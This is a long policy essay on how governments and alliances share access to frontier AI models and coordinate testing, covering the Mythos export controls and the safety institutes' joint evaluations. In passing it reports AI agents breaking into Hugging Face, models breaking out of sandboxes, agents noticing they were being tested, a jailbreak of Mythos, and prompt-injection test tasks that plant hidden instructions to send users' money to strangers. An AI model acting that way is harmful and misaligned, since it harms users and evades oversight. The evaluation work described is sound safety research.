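The Act does not cover the most sensitive knowledge. It exempts AI that serves only military or security purposes, and the EU's founding treaties let a government withhold information if it believes disclosure would harm its essential security interests. If French intelligence found that a model was unusually good at attacking power stations, the Act would not oblige France to tell Germany. A model may also fall outside the AI Office's authority if its developer keeps it out of Europe or uses it only internally. The Office's leverage comes from a market of about 450 million people, and it is weakest before a model goes on sale, when a warning would be most useful.

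### The argument for a coalition of democracies

Some people think that, besides coordinating, a bloc should get ahead in AI and use its position to decide how the technology spreads. Dario Amodei of Anthropic set out this "entente" strategy in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*.

1. Powerful AI will give a large military and economic advantage to whoever has it.
2. AI does not favour democracy by nature, and it improves surveillance and propaganda, on which autocrats rely.
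3. Democracies therefore need the upper hand when such systems arrive, so that autocracies cannot overpower them.
4. They can gain a clear lead, even if only a temporary one, by securing their supply chains, building quickly and keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from adversaries.
5. With that lead they can deter opponents by military strength, and offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in return for support.
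6. Eventually even their adversaries will do better by taking the offer than by competing.

Amodei hoped the result might be an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union fell. In a January 2025 essay on the Chinese company DeepSeek, he added that a short lead might become a long one because AI systems can eventually help build better AI systems.

Amodei's later statements give more weight to safety rules. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Jordan Ryan, 2026) summarises his June 2026 essay on AI policy. By that account, he wants independent testing of models above a set amount of computing power, and governments able to block or reverse a release that poses unacceptable risk from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that speeds up the other three. A coalition of democracies would coordinate these rules, share chips among trusted partners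 and restrict adversaries' access, with universal participation as a longer-term aim. His call that September for a safety slowdown fits this plan if the coalition is far enough ahead to slow down without losing its lead.

The argument therefore depends on the size of the lead, which Epoch AI and CAISI estimate at well under a year. Pax Silica took eleven months after its founding to produce a shared definition of what its members should protect, and most of them did not sign. A coalition that negotiates this slowly would struggle to agree on terms for the rest of the world before its lead ran out. The argument looks stronger if chip controls widen the gap or if AI-assisted research lets the leader move further ahead, as Amodei expects.

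It is also unclear who would hold the lead. American companies develop nearly all of the coalition's frontier models, and Washington has cut off foreign users at short notice. An ally might see a slower Chinese programme as a benefit in itself, but it has no assurance of a say in the terms the United States later offers. Pax Silica is a poor test of Amodei's idea because it includes monarchies such as Qatar and the UAE, while the democracies Brazil and South Africa have signed up to WAICO.

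### What a coalition can see, and who will accept its rules

Ryan, a former UN official, objects that the dangers Amodei describes extend beyond the coalition's borders. A biological weapon designed with a model's help would threaten people whatever their government's politics. Ryan thinks a coalition would struggle to manage such risks because it would have to see where they arise, including in countries it does not trust, and get outsiders to follow rules they had no part in writing.

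A defender of the coalition could answer that many of the risks arise within its member countries. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 belonged to OpenAI, an American company, and better testing of American models would cover most of the frontier. The coalition can also learn a good deal about Chinese models from outside, as CAISI did when it tested DeepSeek's published weights without the company's help. But this works only while Chinese companies keep publishing weights, and it shows nothing about the models they use internally or the accidents they never report. Ryan's objection seems right on those matters, and a coalition would need some arrangement with China to learn about them.

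Ryan considers the objection that such an arrangement might be impossible to verify. Negotiators spent years on an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, and the effort collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. Ryan answers that governments should start work on verification early because it is hard. This does not show that the work will succeed, but the difficulty also counts against the coalition, because any terms it set for China would need the same kind of verification.

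Supporters can defend the bloc's legitimacy by pointing to Amodei's widening circle, in which countries join later and share the benefits. Pax Silica grew from seven signatories to 25 in eight months, which shows that governments will join an American-led group when it offers them something. But governments that join to get chips may not accept another country's safety rules. Ryan notes that developing countries appear in Amodei's plan only as recipients, although many have weak cyber defences and hospitals that could not cope with an epidemic. He also argues that democracies weaken their claim to write rules for others when they exclude the people who must live under those rules.

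Ryan's preferred precedent is the nuclear age, which produced a non-proliferation treaty and an inspection agency for rivals as well as friends. That history also partly supports the entente strategy, because it shows that a very small group can write rules that most of the world accepts. The United States and the Soviet Union worked out much of the Non-Proliferation Treaty between themselves and presented identical drafts to other governments in 1967, and almost every country eventually joined. But those two countries were the main rivals, whereas the entente strategy would bring in the rival only at the end. Ryan would go further and let a body with support beyond any one coalition certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. Washington and Beijing would both have to let it inspect their companies, and neither has shown much sign of doing so.

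### China's objection and Western doubts about WAICO

China's case against exclusive groups starts from the claim that everyone should benefit from AI. Its 2025 plan for AI governance calls the technology "an international public good" (Xinhua, *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Xi presented WAICO as an answer to the Global South, and that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said at the same event that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies".

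Beijing has an obvious interest in this argument, since American chip controls are aimed chiefly at China. But India, Singapore and the UAE, all American partners, made a similar complaint about the 2025 export rule. China's release of open weights also lends some support to its talk of a public good. The US government denies the charge of exclusion, calling Pax Silica "a positive-sum partnership" that is "not about isolating others", as quoted in LatestLY's *US forms Pax Silica with allies* (2025). The State Department has since made that denial less credible by drafting a letter that warns partners against joining rival initiatives.

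The objection is more persuasive for safety standards than for chips or warnings about unpatched software flaws. Chips carry some risk, and China would presumably also share such warnings only with a small group.

Western doubts about WAICO concern its purpose and who controls it. Brookings sees it as part of a Chinese ambition to build alternative institutions for governing AI. China Economic Review, drawing on the Chinese business magazine Caixin, describes it as an attempt to shape the rules outside the UN system. Klerk.ru, by contrast, describes the UN as WAICO's central platform, and Guterres attended the signing. These accounts are compatible because a separate organisation can promise to follow the UN Charter while its host has far more influence over it than any one country has over the UN. China proposed WAICO, hosts it, keeps its treaty and is the only member with frontier developers.

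A Western government would also hesitate to share sensitive test results with WAICO because its members include Russia and Iran, but it could still work with WAICO on standards or definitions. The doubts about China's motives are harder to settle from the founding documents. WAICO would look much more like a safety body if Chinese companies began giving its members unpublished test results or timely incident reports, as would Pax Silica if American companies did the same for its members.

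Emrys Schoemaker, of the Graduate Institute in Geneva, argues that both offers leave a poorer state to "accept this patron or that one", and would rather see such states pool their money and computing power. His example is the Africa AI Council, which the Smart Africa alliance set up in November 2025, but he concedes that donors and governments have announced far more for the related $60 billion fund than they have paid out. A regional group of this kind could test open-weight models without asking the US or China, but it would still depend on one of them to test unreleased models.

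## Alliances: how the United States and its allies shared access to frontier models

Security allies have had decades to work out how to share secrets, unlike Pax Silica and WAICO. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos was an unusual test of those practices in 2026 because it was very good at breaking into computer systems. British testers examined it early, did not test a later version, and were testing Anthropic's models again by November. The European Union's cybersecurity agency had to wait until September for access.

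### How allies exchange secrets

Intelligence sharing among close allies follows the pattern of the UKUSA agreement, which Britain and the United States signed in March 1946 to continue their wartime work on intercepted communications. Canada, Australia and New Zealand joined over the following decade, and the group became known as Five Eyes. Under the 1946 text, which the two governments published in 2010, each side by default gives the other its intercepted messages, translations and code-breaking results, and may hold something back only if the other agrees.

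Each government vets the officials who will see such material and clears them up to a certain grade of secrecy. It also treats its partner's grades as equivalent to its own, so a British top-secret paper gets the same protection in Washington as an American one. A cleared official must also need the information for a particular job.

Originator control applies within the recipient's government as well as abroad. Suppose American testers told British testers, under these rules, that an unreleased model could disable power stations. The British testers would need American consent before warning their own energy regulator or France. The restriction on warning France is called the third-party rule. The Americans could agree to release a shorter version that left out how they knew. UKUSA went further and barred each side from working with any other country on communications intelligence unless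 its partner agreed.

Allies also sort one another into tiers. The five UKUSA members call each other second parties. Other countries with American agreements are third parties. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 listed about 30 of these, including Germany and France. Third parties receive selected reports, and the United States reserves the right to spy on them. Washington cut back the intelligence it gave even to a second party, New Zealand, during their dispute over nuclear ships in the 1980s.

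A 2010 British court case showed how seriously the United States takes originator control. The Court of Appeal in London ordered ministers to publish seven paragraphs based on American intelligence about the treatment of Binyam Mohamed, a former Guantánamo detainee. The foreign secretary, David Miliband, had argued that publication would break the rule and might lead Washington to share less. The White House said the judgment would complicate intelligence sharing, and in 2013 Parliament limited the courts' power to order such disclosures.

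These rules fit AI models imperfectly. An intelligence report belongs to the government that produced it, but a frontier model belongs to a company, so a foreign tester in effect needs the consent of two originators, the company and its government.

### Why the stronger partner sets the terms

A state that shares intelligence risks its partner leaking it or sending back exaggerated or invented reports. Secrecy makes both kinds of cheating hard to detect. The political scientist James Igoe Walsh argued in *The International Politics of Intelligence Sharing* (2010) that hierarchy can take the place of the trust that many writers consider necessary for sharing. The stronger state gets a say in how the weaker one runs its intelligence work, checks whether it keeps its promises and punishes it if it does not. The weaker state accepts this because it values the intelligence more than the independence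 it gives up.

West Germany's foreign intelligence service began as an organisation that the US Army, and later the CIA, funded and supervised until the West German government took it over in 1956. Its head, Reinhard Gehlen, had been a general in Hitler's army. American officials had good reason to distrust its staff, but supervision let them use its reports.

A threat to stop sharing works only if stopping would hurt the weaker partner more than the stronger one. In March 2025, after a public quarrel between the two presidents, the United States paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine, which had no other supplier of comparable quality. It resumed sharing about a week later, when Ukraine accepted an American ceasefire proposal.

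Britain is in a similar position over frontier models, and Washington does not even need inspectors in London, because an American company can switch off hosted access. On Walsh's reasoning, the United States should be able to set the terms and Britain should mostly accept them. Britain can offer AISI's skill at testing in return. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, said AISI had more overall capacity than its American counterpart, CAISI, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Americans also benefit if AISI finds a dangerous flaw that CAISI missed, but the United States needs this second opinion less than Britain needs access to the model.

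### The 2024 agreement between the institutes

The British and American institutes signed an agreement in April 2024, when both were a few months old. According to the AI Security Institute's summary, they agreed to test advanced models jointly, share research and access to models, and exchange staff. The governments planned at least one joint test on a publicly available model and said they would seek similar partnerships with other countries.

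The agreement was a memorandum of understanding, which governments use when they do not want to create legal duties. The companies did not sign it, so the institutes could share access to a model only as far as its developer allowed. When the two governments announced the agreement, they did not say who would test a new model first or how much notice one side would give before it stopped cooperating. Under UKUSA, by contrast, each side needs the other's consent to withhold anything.

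In late 2024 the institutes nevertheless tested two models together before release, OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes how both companies reported in October 2025 that they were working with both institutes to find weaknesses in the companies' safeguards. The joint test of the Chinese model Kimi K3 followed in July 2026, weeks after the US government had cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models. That test was probably easier to arrange because the US government didn't have to approve the export of a Chinese model.

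### The limited release of Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and said the model had found thousands of unknown software flaws, some decades old. The company gave the model to selected organisations instead of selling it to the public, and called this arrangement Project Glasswing. Its purpose was to let those organisations find and repair flaws before attackers found them.

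AISI tested the model that month. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* describes a simulated network attack, like the one Kimi K3 later attempted, that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete all 32 steps. It did so in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. AISI cautioned that the network had no defenders and that the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. A newer version succeeded in six of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. It was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

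The EU had no such access, although most of its members are American allies through NATO. After European lobbying, Anthropic proposed in late May to let the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, use the model. The two sides then spent months arguing over the type and scope of access (Business Standard, *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release*, 2026).

The White House opposed wider access. On 2 June it published an executive order under which companies may voluntarily show the US government their most capable models before any other "trusted partner" sees them. A classified threshold determines which models qualify, so outsiders cannot check whether the government applies it consistently. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that Anthropic announced an expansion of Mythos access the same day. The company planned to add 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

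### The June cut-off

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos for the general public with stricter safeguards. An American official told Axios' *Scoop* that officials had tried and failed to get the company to pause its latest releases. On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter that put Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls. The letter, quoted by RUSI, ordered the company to suspend access by "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States", including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company would need a licence to give any of these people access, and faced penalties if it did so without one.

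Anthropic shut off both models for all its customers, including Americans, because it could not otherwise be sure of complying with the order. It called the order a misunderstanding. The research firm Gartner said no government had previously blocked an AI model that customers were already using, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*.

A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI, Britain's testing body, was among "only a handful of organisations" to have had access to Mythos and Fable before release, as Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records. This early access did not help the British companies and public bodies that had started to use Fable and lost it overnight.

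The US government reversed course within three weeks. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June but kept the power to withdraw access again, Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reports. By then Anthropic had tightened its safeguards and offered the US government more early access, according to a summary in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Fable became available to the public again, but foreign institutions still did not know whether they would get access to Mythos.

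### Mythos 5.1 and the September request

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had given the model to comparable American organisations beforehand, but not to AISI. In a letter, AISI confirmed that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access. British officials feared a wider turn towards protectionism among American AI companies. In public, the government was more diplomatic and pointed out that AISI had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

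On 10 September, the European Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. Anthropic had replaced that version nine days earlier, and ENISA did not get the new one.

Such a delay matters because models' cyber abilities have been growing so fast. AISI measures these abilities by how long a human expert would need for the tasks that models can complete. In February it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, which means it grows about 1.6-fold in three months (2<sup>3/4.7</sup> ≈ 1.56). Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. An agency that tests a three-month-old model therefore learns a good deal about what criminals may soon have, but less about what the most capable attackers could do now.

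Later in September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American officials test new models first, citing two anonymous sources, one of them a senior administration official. The reports do not say when the White House first made the request, so it is unclear whether it explains the missing test of Mythos 5.1. British ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more broadly.

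### When British access resumed, and on what terms

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had dropped its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Narayan, the British AI minister, said in a speech at Imperial College London that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. He credited several weeks of talks with the US government and the companies, including a meeting that King Charles hosted for AI developers at Dumfries House in Scotland, as quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*.

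The only model Narayan named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so his example did not show that OpenAI or Anthropic, the companies in the reported request, had resumed sharing. Evidence for Anthropic came in November with Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, two versions of the same underlying model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that AISI, METR and another outside evaluator tested that model before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, presents findings from its pre-release testing, including work on Mythos 5.2. Access had therefore resumed by 12 October for at least one company's newest model, and by early November for Anthropic's.

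The terms are much the same as before. AISI still depends on voluntary agreements, which the companies can now honour without going against the White House. Neither government has announced a treaty or a guaranteed period of notice. The June executive order still offers American officials access first, and as far as public reports show, the October reversal did not change that. British testers may therefore get a model before its release but after the Americans.

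Another interruption could be hard for outsiders to spot. The public learned about Mythos 5.1 from a newspaper. When an MP asked in January 2026 which developers had given AISI their newest models before release, Narayan (2026) replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the government does not give a running commentary on testing.

MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, wants a regulator that can compel companies to hand over models for testing. This power would help much more against a reluctant company than against the US government. A company under an American export order would have to break one country's law to obey the other's, and might stop selling the model in Britain. The EU already has such a law, but according to RUSI, companies are wary of giving models to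 its AI Office because it is a regulator. Companies may have been willing to show AISI so much partly because it lacks a regulator's powers.

### Security, leverage or the company's own choice

The security case for the restrictions is strongest in June. Another company said it had found a jailbreak for Mythos, a way to get round the model's safeguards, and AISI's results give an idea of what an attacker could do with one. An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps for a few weeks. The controls lasted 18 days. The order restricted access by nationality, which is a strange way to deal with a software flaw, but export law may explain why. It gives the Commerce Department power over what foreigners receive, and much less over what Americans buy from each other.

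Even so, the order was poorly targeted, because a jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. Anthropic described the flaw as narrow, which would mean that it unlocked only some forbidden tasks. The order also shut out people who could have helped to fix it, including the company's foreign engineers. RUSI similarly argues that outside evaluators need more access as models improve if they are to help developers find jailbreaks. The September request is even harder to defend on these grounds, because no official publicly described a new flaw. A government might reasonably want a few weeks to fix its own networks before anyone else sees a model, but it could do that while a trusted ally tested the model.

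If the United States was using access as leverage, we would expect it to have asked for something in return. It did get more early access from Anthropic, but there is less evidence that it got anything from its allies. The EU signed the Pax Silica declaration while the June controls were in force. Axios noted the coincidence but did not report a bargain, and a Commission spokesman said that European law was "not up for negotiation". Britain regained its access in October, and neither side has announced any concession.

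Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expects the situation to get worse. He argues that Washington increasingly regards its lead in AI as a security asset, and may see a British-led network of testers as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, suggested that Britain might get models earlier if it regulated online speech less. That is the kind of trade we would expect if the United States were using access as leverage, though no official has proposed it. Whether or not it planned to, the United States has gained leverage over its allies, because they have now seen how quickly it can cut off their access.

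Using that power gives allies a reason to look for alternatives. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, responded to the June order by warning against relying on a single option. A group of British companies that includes the arms maker BAE Systems announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model, and the British government is putting £500 million into domestic AI companies, a modest sum by the standards of frontier AI. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment thinks Chinese open-weight models will be an attractive backup for some uses, but he thinks no country is close enough to the United States in chips and data centres to make Washington reconsider. This fits Walsh's theory, in which weaker partners complain and look for alternatives but accept the terms in the meantime.

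Anthropic itself probably decided not to have AISI test Mythos 5.1, since OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra to AISI at about the same time. If there was a general American ban, it did not stop OpenAI. But Anthropic was under government pressure. The Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk, and the Commerce Department had shut down its best products in June. Anthropic also withheld Mythos 5.1 from every organisation outside the United States, which suggests caution towards Washington more than a quarrel with AISI. Anthropic has not explained its reasons, so this is a guess.

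The Next Web suggested that AISI's exclusion could be judged an exception or a policy by whether AISI got Anthropic's next frontier model before release. AISI did get that model, Mythos 5.2, before release. This is evidence against a lasting policy of exclusion, though the White House's reported request in between shows that such a policy was at least under consideration. Most likely, the government took a crude measure in June in response to a real security worry, and Anthropic then became more careful than it had to be.

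### The Five Eyes statement

Shortly after the June order, the signals intelligence agencies of all five UKUSA members issued a rare joint warning about frontier AI and cyberattacks. They expected the models to transform both attack and defence sooner than industry assumed: "The timeline is not years, it is months." The Decoder's *Five Eyes intelligence alliance says frontier AI models could reshape offensive cyber operations* reports that the agencies urged political and business leaders to act at once and to treat cyber risk as a job for top management as well as technicians.

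Here the allies shared only a judgement, which is much easier to share than a model. All five agencies could approve the wording, which settled any question of originator control, and attackers learned almost nothing useful from it. A hospital in New Zealand could act on the advice by installing updates faster, even if nobody there had ever used Mythos. But the hospital could not check the forecast or find out which of its own systems Mythos would break into first.

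The agencies probably did not all have the same evidence. American intelligence services had early access to Anthropic's models, and the company's staff were working with the National Security Agency. Britain had AISI's tests. It is not publicly known how much the Americans showed Canada, Australia and New Zealand. UKUSA obliges its members to share intercepted communications, but it was written long before the question of whether it covers a company's AI model could arise. Britain's early access to Mythos seems to have come from AISI's skill and its relations with the companies rather than from the intelligence alliance, since Canada has belonged to the same alliance for more than 70 years and its prime minister was among those complaining about the cut-off.

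## Ad hoc networks: the safety institutes' network and other single-purpose groups

AISI, the British institute that tested Mythos early, also belongs to a group of ten testing bodies. The members have no treaty with one another and have mostly compared their methods on models that anyone can download. The group began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) in December 2025.

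### Ten members and no duties

The Network grew out of a statement of intent that governments signed at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul, but the US government named Kenya as the last initial member instead, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). The United States was the first chair (DataGuidance, *Departments of Commerce and State launch International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, 2024). The United Kingdom became Network Coordinator when the members met in San Diego in December 2025, according to its government.

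In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) listed research, testing, guidance and inclusion as its areas of work. Members "plan" to share their most relevant research results "as appropriate". Their work on testing "may include" joint exercises and sharing the results of domestic evaluations, also "as appropriate". The statement does not define the phrase, so each institute decides for itself what is appropriate. An institute could find a dangerous ability in an unreleased model and tell no other member without breaking a promise.

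Just before the launch, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) pointed out in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* that the Network had no formal procedure for admitting members or making decisions. They called it more a gathering of separate bodies than a body in its own right. They proposed tiers of membership, a secretariat and secure information channels like those financial intelligence units use against money laundering. Britain's coordinating role is the closest the Network has publicly come to any of this. They also suggested that institutes share methods for testing national-security risks only where their governments already share intelligence, which would leave the most sensitive work to the alliances.

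### The 2024 pilot

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint test in October and November 2024, before the Network had formally met. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on three public benchmarks. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) acknowledged that at least two of the benchmarks were probably already too easy for current models, but it wanted to study how to test together, not to learn anything new about Llama.

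On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples before each question, but Singapore scored 89.9%, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. The teams exchanged their code and logs and read the model's answers together. They traced the gap to how their software picked out the final answer and how much text it allowed for the model's reasoning. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

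The second benchmark, SQuAD 2.0, tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text does not answer. The American team scored 82.7, Singapore's 77.5 and Britain's 73.3 on F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. This time the teams deliberately gave the model different instructions to see how much that affected the results. The Americans asked it to reason step by step and spent longer refining their wording, while the other two teams used basic instructions. The American score is a better guide to what the model can do with expert help, while the other scores better show what an ordinary user would get.

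The American institute also tested the model in 14 languages. The model did far better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili, but all the worked examples were in English, which may have lowered its scores in the other languages.

The pilot was useful even though it revealed no danger. If two governments had exchanged only their GSM8K scores, they would have seen a difference of 6.5 percentage points for the same model and could not have known that a software setting caused it.

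### Ten languages

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, which had a multilingual part and a cybersecurity part. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes published the first results in February 2025 in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*. The full results of the multilingual part, from the same 2025 tests, are in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, January 2026).

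Singapore tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round the models' safeguards. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people at the institutes then judged the answers in their own languages. Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests on their own systems.

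The human judges accepted 85.1% of one model's answers on average and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, and weakest against deliberate attempts to get round them. On privacy, however, English scored below the best other language, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other. Vij and colleagues do not say which model was which, so the results would be of little use to a ministry choosing between the two, even though both models were public.

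The automated judge disagreed with the humans on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. It often wrongly accepted answers that began with a warning and then helped anyway. When asked whether a named man's lock of hair could be used for a DNA test, one model recommended getting legal advice but also explained that the hair needed its root and proper storage. The human rejected this answer, but the judge accepted it because of the warning.

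Local knowledge also exposed errors in the test. Canada's reviewers noticed that a prompt about infringing the copyright of *The Waste Land* made no sense under Canadian law, because T. S. Eliot's works had been out of copyright there since 2016. A single institute could easily have missed this. The scores are less reliable, because most languages had one test run and only a few reviewers.

### Agents, fraud and hacking

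The third exercise, in July 2025, dealt with AI agents. The institutes published it to coincide with a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), another January paper about earlier tests, describes both parts of the exercise.

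Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools so the agents could do no real harm. The languages now included Hindi but no longer included Cantonese or Malay. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were innocent but led the agent to a file or website with a hidden instruction, such as to send the user's money to a stranger. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks.

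The larger agent, a closed model, passed 46% of its tasks on average, and the smaller, open-weight one passed 23%. These pass rates somewhat understate the agents' safety, because an agent also failed if it could not complete an innocent task, which happened about 30% of the time in English. Some agents noticed that they were in a simulation, so they might have acted differently in real use. The two automated judges disagreed with humans on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language, and did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

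France and South Korea added their own experiments. France tried another model and a simpler set of instructions for the judge. South Korea changed the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, and found no significant effect on safety. It also found that larger models generally passed more often than smaller ones.

Britain led the cybersecurity part and ran the tests with Australia and the EU's AI Office. They gave two open models hacking puzzles from two benchmarks, Cybench and Intercode, and changed one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark affected success far more than any setting did. One model used up its allowance of 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) in about 81% of its failed attempts at Cybench, but doubling the allowance hardly helped. Running ten attempts at each puzzle instead of five also did little to reduce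 the uncertainty. An institute with a small budget could save a good deal of money by keeping to the smaller allowance and five attempts, though a more capable model might make better use of a larger allowance.

The United States did not take part in the third exercise, although the testers used CAISI's version of Cybench. The Network had published no fourth exercise by October 2026, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026).

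### What the members agreed in 2026

After the San Diego meeting, the members published eight points of agreement, which appear in the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The members agreed that evaluators should decide what they want to find out before they start, and choose whether to measure a model's best performance or its likely performance in normal use. Evaluators should check their results for faults, state how uncertain they are, and consider different languages and cultures. They should also report each evaluation separately, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and make the main findings clear to non-specialists. Several of these points match lessons from the joint tests. For example, the SQuAD scores showed how much a result can change when testers put more work into their instructions.

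The members left five questions open:

- Does every evaluation need a theory of how the ability it measures could lead to harm?
- What should evaluators with limited money and time test first?
- Which information should they share, and which should they withhold?
- How flexible should report templates be?
- How should they test whole AI systems, as opposed to the models inside them?

Individual institutes answered three of these questions in July 2026, when the Network met in Seoul. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises their answers. Canada's institute argued for as much transparency as possible, but would withhold test questions about weapons or hacking and details of successful attacks on safeguards. France's would start from the decision a test is meant to inform, and run cheap tests before expensive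 ones. Singapore's recommended realistic test environments and a mixture of automated and human scoring. The Network has not agreed to any of these positions. On sharing, its members have so far agreed only that the question is open. Thurnherr's proposal for what Britain and the United States should pass on remains one researcher's suggestion.

The Network also completed its first joint guidance in July. It covers how to choose a benchmark, make results comparable, get a model's best performance, and keep logs. The Australian government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) explains that the guidance concerns tests that software scores without direct human judgement, often with the help of another model. The joint tests had shown how unreliable this kind of scoring can be, so common rules should help even institutes that never exchange a confidential result.

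### Company reports and a shared scientific review

Two other efforts pool information without asking governments to reveal secrets. Japan started the first, the Hiroshima Process, during its 2023 presidency of the G7, as Araujo and colleagues recount. That year, the G7 countries agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, opened a reporting framework in which companies answer a common questionnaire about how they follow the code. The OECD publishes the answers, so governments without a testing institute can read them too. But companies choose whether to take part and what to say, and the OECD does not test their models, so the framework is better for comparing companies' stated practices than for finding out whether a model is dangerous.

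The second is the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by Yoshua Bengio. Governments commissioned it at the first AI safety summit, in Britain in November 2023, and the first full edition appeared in January 2025. The report reviews published research, and a panel of advisers nominated by governments comments on the drafts. Rivals can take part because nobody has to disclose a secret, and the panel for the first full edition included a Chinese scientist. The *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK* says the two governments expect their institutes to work together on future reports of this kind. The report gives ministers a common account of the evidence, which may help when they disagree about how serious a risk is, but an annual review is too slow to warn anyone about a particular model.

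### Speed, cost and room for non-allies

The institutes' informality let them start quickly. Three of them designed, ran and corrected the pilot in about two months, while Pax Silica took eleven months to define what its members should protect. The Network is probably cheap to run, because it has no secretariat and Singapore's testing software is free, but translating thousands of prompts and judging the answers by hand takes a lot of staff time.

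The Network also survived a change of US government that could easily have ended it. A week after the launch, Hersey (2024) asked in *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* whether doubts about the American institute's future would hamper cooperation. The Trump administration took office two months later and removed "safety" from the institute's name, but it hosted the Network's San Diego meeting in December 2025. Staying in required very little of the new administration, which had inherited no promises it might have wanted to break.

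States that are not allies can also take part in the Network. Singapore has no defence treaty with the United States, and Kenya signed the founding agreement of China's WAICO in July 2026 while still a member of the Network. China itself is not a member. Adan, Guest and Araujo suggested admitting Chinese scientists or university centres as associates or observers, but the Network has not announced any such plan. The United States and China have discussed AI incidents through a separate channel.

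### What members cannot count on

Membership in the Network does not give an institute the right to test a new model. The joint exercises mostly used open-weight models, and no published account describes a test of an unreleased model. While the Network was running its pilot on Llama, the British and American institutes were testing unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic under their own agreement. The EU belonged to the Network throughout 2026 but still had to negotiate with Anthropic for months before its cybersecurity agency could use Mythos.

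Members can make their own arrangements with developers and with each other. Canada's institute has a memorandum of understanding with the Canadian developer Cohere and a research partnership with its British counterpart, according to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*. The memorandum may give it access to Cohere's models, but not to the stronger American ones.

Some members also depend on others to run the tests. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues recorded what each institute did in the three exercises:

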